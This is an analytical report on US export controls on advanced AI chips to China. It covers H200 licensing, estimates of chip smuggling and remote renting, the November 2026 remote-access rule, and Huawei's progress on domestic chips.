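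The figure of 600,000 chips fits poorly with Nvidia's accounts. For the quarter that ended on October 25, the company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200. Reuters's sources said that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in October, about three times the price a year earlier. At the older price, roughly $37,000 per chip, $2.4 billion buys about 65,000 chips. The number sold would be somewhat higher because Nvidia presumably charges less per chip than a server's full price implies, but 600,000 chips should have brought in many times as much. Earlier quarters cannot make up the difference, since Kessler had described exports as minimal in July. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or the sources' number may be too high. The sales figure is consistent with the report that several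 companies received 10,000 chips each, so tens of thousands is the safest estimate of how many chips reached customers on the mainland.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on November 17 that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why.

The tripling of the server price and Chinese companies' orders for weaker chips both suggest that these companies wanted many more H200s than they could get. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), another Reuters report, describes orders from the three companies for more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s. This professional workstation chip is among the most powerful that Nvidia can still sell in China. Chinese customers had ordered more than 6 million in total, but one source said that Nvidia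 could make no more than 3 million for the whole world in 2027. Another said that buyers might get only 5 to 10 percent of what they ordered. Nvidia's production, rather than a rule in either country, limits these sales.

### New Matrix

Some doubts about the licenses concern who would have handled the chips. In a New York Times article of November 7, Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) investigated New Matrix, one of the approved companies, which BIS had cleared to assemble H200s into servers for training and running AI models. The Turkish newspaper Gazete Oksijen published the article in translation as *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*.

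The reporters went to the company's registered address, in an industrial park on the northwestern edge of Beijing, and found an empty building with wires hanging where the lights should have been. 彭 (2026), in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*, summarizes their other findings. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the property managers had no record of it. The company was about 17 months old and had almost no online trace of doing business in China. Corporate records connected its owner to Wise Road, a Chinese private equity fund that the US government put on a trade blacklist in 2024.

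Two analysts told The New York Times that New Matrix might be a front for companies connected to the fund. This is their inference, and no government has confirmed it. The office could also be empty because New Matrix is a young company that works elsewhere, or because it never started operating when the chips did not arrive. The case is more damaging to the review process than to New Matrix, because the January rule emphasizes knowing the customer and BIS approved a company that reporters could not find at its address.

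It may not be an isolated case. In September The New York Times had raised questions about another approved company, Maginfra. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated report based on the committee's documents, says both companies appear in several of Nvidia's applications. The committee calls companies named in those applications "possible chip-smuggling fronts". Nvidia has said its approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

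### The dispute in Washington

The administration has defended the sales mainly on economic grounds. Trump said they would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Officials have also argued that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Huang said the restrictions had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI data center chips from nearly all of it to effectively nothing.

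There is also a security argument for the rule. The H200 is a generation behind Blackwell and American customers get priority on supply, so the volume limit should keep China well behind in total computing power even if sales go ahead. According to its text, the rule's conditions are meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

Opponents consider that too low a standard. China is nowhere near exceeding American computing power, so a rule that only prevents it from doing so would still allow a very large increase in its computing power. IFP also estimates that training clusters built from Hopper chips cost only about 50 percent more, which counts against treating the H200 as old technology. A company that cannot get enough chips at any price may find the extra cost worth paying.

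Members of both parties have taken this position. In December 2025, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced a bill to block licenses for such chips for 30 months. Mast, who published the license records, leads the president's party on the House committee. Himes shares this position, although he spoke only of slowing the flow of chips.

The administration's case also depended on China wanting to buy the chips. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted on the day BIS released the rule that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had said China was "rejecting" the H200. If the Chinese government continues to refuse most of the chips, the sales will bring in little tariff revenue, do little to keep Chinese companies on American technology, and do less of the harm that opponents fear.

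### Which government was slowing the flow

On October 21, when Himes called chip restrictions the one real lever, the US was only partly using them. It still blocked sales of Blackwell chips to buyers in China, and in November it extended its license requirements to some data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies. But it had approved far more H200 chips than China let in. His remark makes more sense as advice to an administration that had loosened the restrictions than as a description of its policy.

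Chinese companies were short of advanced chips in the autumn of 2026, but the immediate cause of the H200 shortage was a decision by the Chinese government, which it could reverse at any time. If it admitted all 600,000 chips reported to be in Hong Kong, they would add about a fifth to the computing power that ChinaTalk estimated was available to Chinese companies. BIS can suspend or revoke a license, but this is much easier to enforce while the chips are still in the United States.

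## How Chinese firms get American chips by smuggling and renting

The H200s that both governments have let through are a small part of the American computing power that Chinese companies use. Chinese companies got much more of it without a license. Smugglers took chips into China when officials failed to enforce US law. Companies also rented time on chips in other countries, a practice that grew because it was legal at any scale until November 2026.

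### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the time, or roughly what the American company xAI had.

Epoch made two estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China, one based on chips leaving the lawful supply chain and the other on chips being bought in China. For the first, it added up alleged cases from indictments and news investigations. In most of them, a company outside China bought the chips and middlemen passed them on. The total is about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost nine-tenths of it. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5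 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

Some of the chips in these cases may never have reached China, and investigators do not find every case, so Epoch adjusted the total in both directions. It assumed that investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling. Its middle value of 25 percent draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody knows the rate for chips. If, for example, 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents arrived, the true total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, 600,000 at 25 percent, and about 190,000 at 80 percent. Epoch's median estimate based on these cases is about 530,000.

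To estimate smuggling from the buyers' end, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips, so dealers advertise and reporters can count them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found almost 100 stores. Sales per dealer are much harder to estimate, so Epoch used a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gives a median estimate of about 700,000 chips.

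The two results are close, but both have very wide ranges and depend heavily on journalists' investigations. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap is about the size one would expect if Epoch's estimate is right and Malaysia is a major smuggling route, but it isn't proof, because two countries' customs records often disagree for innocent reasons.

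Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents builds on the CNAS estimate. Epoch's figure is higher mostly because Epoch assumes more of the smuggled chips were recent, powerful models.

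By Epoch's count, smuggling tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The US government contributed to the rise by stopping sales of the H20 in April 2025, which removed a legal alternative. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China over roughly the next three months.

### Renting chips abroad

A company that rents compute sends its data and programs over the internet to a data center, which runs the programs and returns the results, so the chips stay where they are. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing capacity this way was not an export, and reaffirmed it in 2014. A data center in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company chips that nobody could sell to that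 company without a license.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research organization in Washington, wrote in May that two of the largest Chinese companies, Alibaba and ByteDance, seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies could also rent from data centers in the United States, and some probably do. Carnegie thinks they prefer other countries because the US government has more power to collect intelligence within its own borders.

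Carnegie also points out that BIS could have restricted remote access earlier by attaching conditions to chip export licenses. It had not done so, probably because officials did not yet see such access as an imminent threat.

If the US government controlled only shipments, Chinese companies could keep training on the newest American chips by renting them, however well BIS policed the border. To give the US the leverage Himes describes, the restrictions have to cover access to chips as well as shipments.

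### Adding up the two shares

Epoch says that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's compute. IFP estimates that remote access provides a quarter, according to an Economist article cited in *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a Fortune commentary. The two shares are fractions of different totals, so adding them does not show that almost 60 percent of China's compute comes from smuggling and renting.

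Epoch's total covers about 1.2 million H100-equivalents that China bought legally or made itself and 660,000 that smugglers brought in, but no rented chips. The IFP commentary doesn't define its total, which presumably includes rented chips because it gives them as a share of that total. If rented chips are a quarter of the total and Epoch's 1.86 million are the rest, Chinese companies would be renting about 620,000, for a total of about 2.5 million. The smuggled share would then fall from a third to 27 percent.

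| Source of compute | ChinaTalk (H100-equivalents) | Epoch AI and IFP combined (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China | 1.36 million (48%) | 1.2 million (48%) |
| Smuggled | 0.45 million (16%) | 0.66 million (27%) |
| Rented abroad | about 1 million (36%) | 0.62 million (25%) |
| Total | about 2.8 million | about 2.5 million |

The combined column is a rough calculation, because IFP published its figure almost a year after the period that Epoch's figure covers. The two columns differ on whether smuggling or renting provides more compute, but in both, the two together provide about half of the compute available to Chinese companies.

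### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is relevant to both estimates because it rents out computing power and investigators suspect some of its chips went to China. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Huang Le, founded the company in 2023 and ran it from Singapore. It bought many Nvidia chips and let Chinese companies use them in data centers outside China, according to 陳 (2026), *紐時：中國國安部秘密推動AI晶片「反封鎖」行動至少2年*, a Taiwanese summary of New York Times reporting.

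Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 AI chips, between its founding and November 2025. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch considers the remaining 50,000, most of them Blackwells, possibly smuggled and values them at about $1.7 billion. A headline in The Information links Alice Huang to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China.

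The US Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation of Megaspeed in a joint statement in November 2026. They had identified "suspicious activity" in 2024 and worried that chips might have gone to restricted destinations (Greenwood and Cameron, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, 2026). In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That June, US officials and local police inspected Megaspeed in Singapore, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

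A week before the statement, The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had halted its inquiry after a lawyer for Nvidia stepped in, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*. The statement and the report could both be true, since Commerce could have stopped its own work while the Justice Department continued. The order of events does not prove that the lawyer caused the halt.

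Singapore has also been investigating possible false declarations connected with server purchases since February 2025. Its government says the inquiry into Alice Huang is unrelated to espionage. American officials separately allege that she worked with Chinese intelligence to gather information on Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Chinese government calls the espionage allegations "pure fabrication". Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025.

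Jensen Huang told Congress in early December that Nvidia had broken no trade laws, according to the Fortune commentary. He also said he had not believed Alice Huang was a spy and did not think he had ever given her confidential information. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about a month after investigators asked for records, but by then it had sold the company billions of dollars' worth of chips.

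Megaspeed bought far more hardware than Nvidia later found at its sites, and nobody has publicly established where the rest went. Some of it could have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia did not visit, so Epoch's model allows for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips having reached China. The two departments' promise to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" leaves open whether there was any.

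The Megaspeed case also shows how hard it is to tell renting from smuggling in practice. If Chinese customers used the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found, that was probably legal at the time. Their use of the other 50,000 would have been just as legal if those chips had stayed in Malaysia, so an inspector has to count the chips to tell the difference.

### The Ministry of State Security

On November 21, 2026, The New York Times reported that China's main intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, had been working for at least two years to overcome Western export restrictions. A working group under the minister, Chen Yixin, helps Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips and collects intelligence on the semiconductor industry, according to The Hitavada's *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026). The Times cited current and former security officials from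 Asia, the United States and Europe.

In 2026 the ministry also made it a priority to overcome Western technology restrictions and obtain key technologies, 陳 reports. Chen had written in a Communist Party journal in April that China should deepen its "anti-blockade" struggle and solve the problem of technologies it can't get by asking, buying or begging.

Chen's article is public and shows that the ministry treats the restrictions as a serious problem. It doesn't mention smuggling, at least in the passages included in the Taiwanese report, so that part of the story depends on the unnamed officials. The reporting also doesn't include the number of chips the working group obtained. Most cases on Epoch's list look like ordinary commerce, with middlemen selling chips for profit. But the researcher Alex Joske told the Times that the ministry is good at using commercial cover and sometimes doesn't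 tell people they are working for it, so a profit motive doesn't rule out the ministry's involvement.

State support for smuggling would make enforcement harder, because an intelligence agency can replace any broker who quits for fear of prosecution, supply money and false identities, and learn from failed attempts.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

The US government acted against renting with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect the day it was published. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order, but covers the same chips as the earlier rules.

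Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS will review applications case by case, as it does for the H200.

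Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,830, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or roughly 330 of the newer B200s. The illustrative training run that takes 100,000 H100s 145 days would take 760 of them more than 50 years. The threshold is therefore high enough for small customers but too low for training a frontier model at one site. BIS adds together the chips in data centers that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the limit just by splitting them between buildings.

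Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable or deliberately avoiding finding out. BIS says that chip exporters and data centers must investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. A data center that buys chips for a Malaysian bank and later starts renting them to a Chinese AI company above the threshold needs a license for the change. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

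To curb smuggling, the rule also requires a license for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion too high. This applies to every customer except companies with American headquarters or parents, which are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

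BIS has to enforce the rule but apparently did not write it. In a November 15 press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS", said a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

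### Gaps and costs

The rule controls chips rather than renting, so BIS can punish a data center that ignores the 90-day deadline by refusing it more chips. This is a serious threat to a growing company but a weak one to a company that already has all the chips it wants. Wiley concludes that the rule greatly narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely reverse it. The requirement concerns overseas data centers, so it appears to leave Chinese companies free to rent chips inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let BIS license remote access directly.

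The Fortune commentary, citing a CNAS analysis, objects that the rule relies on what chip exporters know about an overseas data center's customers, and proposes formally requiring cloud companies to verify them. ChinaTalk had earlier argued for a similar requirement because, without one, the US government can't know how Chinese companies are using American compute. A data center in Johor can find out who rents its servers much more easily than a California exporter that sold it the chips two years earlier, but it earns money from those customers, which could discourage it from checking.

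The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose which products or videos to show people, may be the hardest part to police. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat, but the chips that run them can also be used to develop AI, and an inspector cannot tell how they are being used by counting them. ByteDance, which owns one of the world's most valuable recommender systems, is also one of the leading Chinese AI developers.

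The most direct cost to American companies is lost business from Chinese customers. The computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad represents roughly $11 billion to $18 billion worth of servers, at the price per unit in the Supermicro case. That range indicates scale but isn't a forecast of losses, because some data centers will get licenses and others will find new customers. Nvidia would lose less than this as long as it can sell every advanced chip it makes to someone else.

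American cloud companies may gain a little in Southeast Asia because, unlike their local competitors, they are exempt from the five-country requirement. They still have to check their customers everywhere, and Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese companies from the rest. The firm also warns that the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data center deals are "contestable," so companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions can't be sure that BIS will leave those deals alone. China could add to the costs, since its Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

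### Enforcement capacity

Checking that chips are where the buyer said they would be eventually requires someone to visit the data centers. BIS has had only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad in recent years, and they are responsible for every controlled product, not just AI chips. US officials became suspicious of Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected it in June 2025. Nvidia's chips improve so quickly that a delay that long can cover much of a chip's most valuable period of use.

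The November rule adds considerably to this work by requiring BIS to judge applications for five more countries, review data centers that serve Chinese companies and monitor changes in who rents which chips. Doubling the bureau's budget, as Kessler requested in July, would help, but new officers need training and permission from the countries where they work.

Modest resources might still achieve something. A data center with thousands of AI chips is a large building that uses a lot of electricity, and only a few companies make the servers. Epoch's list also suggests that a few big operations account for most known smuggling, so stopping one can matter. But that pattern may be misleading, because investigators are more likely to notice big cases. The scores of dealers in China suggest that there are many small ones too.

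### Whether leakage means failure

Critics of the restrictions can make a strong case from these figures. About half of China's compute comes from sources that the rules banned or failed to cover. Smuggling tripled in a year, partly in response to a new restriction. The two companies that Carnegie names trained their best models on hardware that the US government was trying to keep from them. If the US closes one route, buyers with money and the backing of an intelligence agency will presumably look for another.

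Supporters see the same evidence as proof of how much China needs American chips. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which companies would not pay if Huawei's chips were nearly as good. Feith testified that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Reuters, citing three unnamed sources, reported that Chinese companies hurried to reserve computing power abroad while the November rule was still a rumor, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

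But strong demand does not show that enforcement works, because it also makes smuggling more profitable, which attracts more smugglers. A better test is to compare the compute Chinese companies got with what they would have had without restrictions. Applications to sell China 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs in about six months give a rough idea of the latter, though applicants may have inflated them. Smugglers took two years to bring in about a fifth as much computing power. The restrictions have worked by Himes's standard, which is to slow the flow of chips, though much less well than intended. They have failed by Mast's standard, which is to prevent China from getting the chips.

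The table also puts a rough limit on what better enforcement could add. If the US had stopped all smuggling and renting, and Chinese companies had found no substitutes, they would have had about half as much compute. The world's compute grows 2.5-fold per year, so this would have put them about nine months further behind in chips. Their models would probably have been delayed by less, because of efficiency and copying.

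Stopping new smuggling would not recover the chips already in China, which will remain useful for years. But a data center can end a customer's access to rented chips in a day, so the US could reduce China's compute fastest by restricting rentals. The licenses that BIS grants or refuses around the February deadline will determine how much renting continues.

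## China's own chips and the argument about self-sufficiency

Withholding American chips slows Chinese AI only while China cannot make enough good chips of its own. ChinaTalk credited Chinese chipmakers with about a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies, but many of those chips contained silicon from Taiwan and South Korea. To make an AI chip at home, Chinese companies have to design it, print its circuits, supply its memory, package the parts together and write the software that runs on it. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, does some of this well, but its main problem in late 2026 is memory.

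### Design

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to a mid-2026 Epoch AI study. That gives it a score of about 8,000 on BIS's scale, half that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. An American company would still need a license to sell a chip that fast to China. McGuire pointed out in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that the 950 is also slower than the chip it replaces, the Ascend 910C.

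Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950 on 4-bit numbers, within the range of five to eight times that Feith gave the Senate in June 2026. Feith added that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027, a figure from McGuire's comparison of the two companies' published plans. Epoch puts the gap at 17.5 times, apparently comparing Nvidia's new Rubin chip with the 950.

That forecast now looks too high. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that in September 2026 Huawei moved the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. Huawei says each generation will double the speed of the last. If Huawei keeps to the new date, Rubin will be about nine times as fast as Huawei's best chip in 2027, though Nvidia's next chip could widen the gap again. Huawei may also struggle to make enough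 chips. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) noted that Huawei admitted its supply could not keep up at the event where it announced the new date.

Chinese designers still rely on Western software to lay out the billions of transistors on a chip. A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party names Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA as the main suppliers. Chinese companies such as Empyrean sell substitutes. *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, by TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, calls the progress of such substitutes the biggest unknown in Huawei's plans.

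### Printing the circuits

Factories print circuits by projecting patterned light onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and since 2019 the Dutch government, at American urging, has kept them out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. It prints fine lines with them by making several passes over a single layer, which takes longer and leaves more room for error.

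According to Epoch, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half the 224 million of the process TSMC uses for Rubin. Epoch expects TSMC's roughly twofold lead in density to last until 2030. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) put the gap with TSMC at about five years.

Defects also limit how large a piece of silicon, or die, SMIC can make economically. If defects occur at random, the share of dies that work falls exponentially with their area:

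share that work = e<sup>−(defects per mm² × area in mm²)</sup>

Epoch gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip and assumes that 70 percent of the dies work. At the same defect rate, about 18 percent of the 665 mm² dies in the Ascend 910C would work, and about 35 percent of the 400 mm² dies in the 950. Huawei therefore gets roughly twice as much usable silicon from each wafer with the smaller die, which is probably why it accepted a slower chip.

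SMIC can still print many dies. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report from the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) estimate that China has several hundred DUV machines, which can almost certainly print millions of high-end dies in 2026. But each finished Ascend 950 chip needs two dies, plus memory.

### Controls on chipmaking equipment

The ban on EUV machines covers all of China, but many other equipment controls cover only certain Chinese chipmakers, so a supplier can legally sell a machine that is barred for one Chinese company to another. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China spent $38 billion on products and services from major foreign toolmakers in 2024. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024.

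Officials also find it hard to check where a machine ends up. An American inspector needs the Chinese government's permission to visit a factory, may wait months for it, and goes with a security escort. Huali, another Chinese manufacturer, was preparing a production line in Shanghai for 7-nanometer chips, roughly SMIC's level. The US had not yet put the factory on its trade blacklist, and Huali may have all the machines it needs by the time that happens.

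The US briefly tried to extend its blacklist to companies at least half owned by one already on it. Feith testified that the administration shelved this rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate. He also complained that American toolmakers ship to China from their foreign plants, and that Dutch and Japanese companies sell China what American companies may not.

Fedasiuk and Torres want the US and its allies to define restricted machines by what they can do, deny export licenses by default to buyers anywhere in China, and stop servicing the DUV machines already there. The service ban may matter most now, because China has already bought so many machines, and even those ASML sold years ago need constant repairs and spare parts. A ban would also give Chinese factories more reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers, and some factories already use third-party engineers and second-hand parts to upgrade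 ASML machines.

### The chips TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei got many of its dies from Taiwan. In 2020 the US barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei, but in October 2024 researchers found a TSMC die inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo had ordered nearly three million of these dies as its own products and diverted them to Huawei. Epoch values the wafers at about $500 million.

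The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Even if all of them had been 910Cs, which contain two dies each, they would have needed only 2.6 million dies, not counting losses. The diverted TSMC dies could account for most of Huawei's output in those years, so its past sales are weak evidence of what SMIC can do.

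Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. By then, BIS had told manufacturers to check more carefully who their customers were, but the committee says the rule still exempts some simpler chips. Feith warned of another possible gap that would let Chinese companies order advanced chips from TSMC or Samsung.

### Memory

SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million memory stacks before the US restricted exports in December 2024, and Epoch expected the stockpile to run out in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had predicted in September 2025 that memory would become Huawei's bottleneck in 2026.

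Huawei designed two versions of the Ascend 950 to cope with the shortage of fast memory. The 950PR uses slower memory that China can make in quantity. It is mainly for processing users' requests, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed. The 950DT has memory two and a half times as fast, which it needs to generate the answers. Huawei says it developed the memory for both but has not disclosed who manufactures it.

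CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is the most likely domestic supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis estimates that it will increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. Progress may be slower. Downing (2026) reported on November 25, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Epoch had assumed that about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips would use Chinese memory in 2026. Without those chips, its estimate of Huawei's total computing power for the year would fall by about 14 percent.

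Prices have risen accordingly. Reuters' *Exclusive-China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that the 950DT costs more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, up 20 to 50 percent from two months earlier. Epoch assumed a price of $20,000 when it calculated that Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. At the newer price, the B300 does more than six times as much.

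Huawei still depends on Korean memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Huawei told some customers its next flagship would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some of them to find that memory themselves. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of one unit rose from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. Both Korean companies say they obey the rules, and the story comes mostly from anonymous dealers who gave no volumes. But Reuters's sources also described Chinese chipmakers buying memory on the grey market at several times the foreign price.

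### Packaging and software

Packaging joins dies and memory so closely that they work as one device. Chinese companies have done this work for foreign customers for decades, and Huawei hopes to use their expertise to get around SMIC's limits. It plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Huawei reports that its 2026 phone chip fits 54 percent more transistors this way and uses 41 percent less power.

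Stacking is harder for an AI chip because it gives off hundreds of watts of heat, while a phone chip gives off perhaps ten. Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030, and Nvidia is reportedly due to stack more advanced circuits in 2028. TechInsights regards LogicFolding as a new name for advanced packaging and says the idea has made little progress in five decades because of cost and heat. Export controls are a smaller obstacle to stacking because they do not cover most of the bonding tools. Besi, a Dutch maker of these tools, got 45 percent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year.

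Software is a weaker point, because most AI developers write for Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia when even Huawei's engineers could not complete a run. *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, found that leading Chinese laboratories still trained largely on Nvidia chips but used more domestic ones to run the finished models. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half the number Epoch expected Huawei to make in 2026.

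If Meituan did train its model on Chinese chips, as it says, software is becoming less of an obstacle to training.

### How much Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It based this on how many chips each source of memory could support. Half would be 950PRs, which use slower memory, 430,000 would be 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and 320,000 would be 950DTs. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents that year, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the upper end of the uncertainty range. Epoch also assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of China's production, which would put the country's total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of Nvidia's.

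Feith gave the Senate a lower figure of 1 to 2 percent. It comes from IFP, which estimated that in 2026 Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s and the United States 6.89 million. Dividing the numbers gives 0.9 to 2.3 percent, so Feith rounded fairly. "US production" is a loose description because TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan for American companies.

Miller (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told another Senate committee that China's capacity for chips below 7 nanometers would be under 5 percent of the West's in 2026 and 2027. Miller's figure is for factory capacity and Feith's is for computing power, but both cited the same IFP analysis, so their testimonies are not independent evidence. Feith's figure was also at least six months old when he used it.

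The White House reportedly relied on much higher numbers when it decided to allow H200 sales. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) quotes a Bloomberg report that officials expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. They had also concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. The committee replied that Huawei's system needs more than five times as many chips, 384 against 72, and that the 910C's main parts came from Taiwan and South Korea.

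| Estimate | Ascends made in 2025 | Ascends made in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | not given | not given |
| McGuire, middle case, December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | under 3% |
| McGuire, high case, December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | about 4% |
| White House, as reported in December 2025 | not given | "a few million" | about 10%, if 3 million |
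| Epoch AI, mid-2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | under 4% |

The White House figure seems to have been too high, since Epoch's estimate is 1.5 million chips and half of those are the weaker 950PR. But the Commerce Department's figure for 2025 was too low by a factor of four if Epoch and SemiAnalysis are right, and McGuire's deliberately generous estimate for that year was about correct. Forecasters underestimated how many chips Huawei could make with stockpiled foreign parts, though it cannot repeat that once the parts run out.

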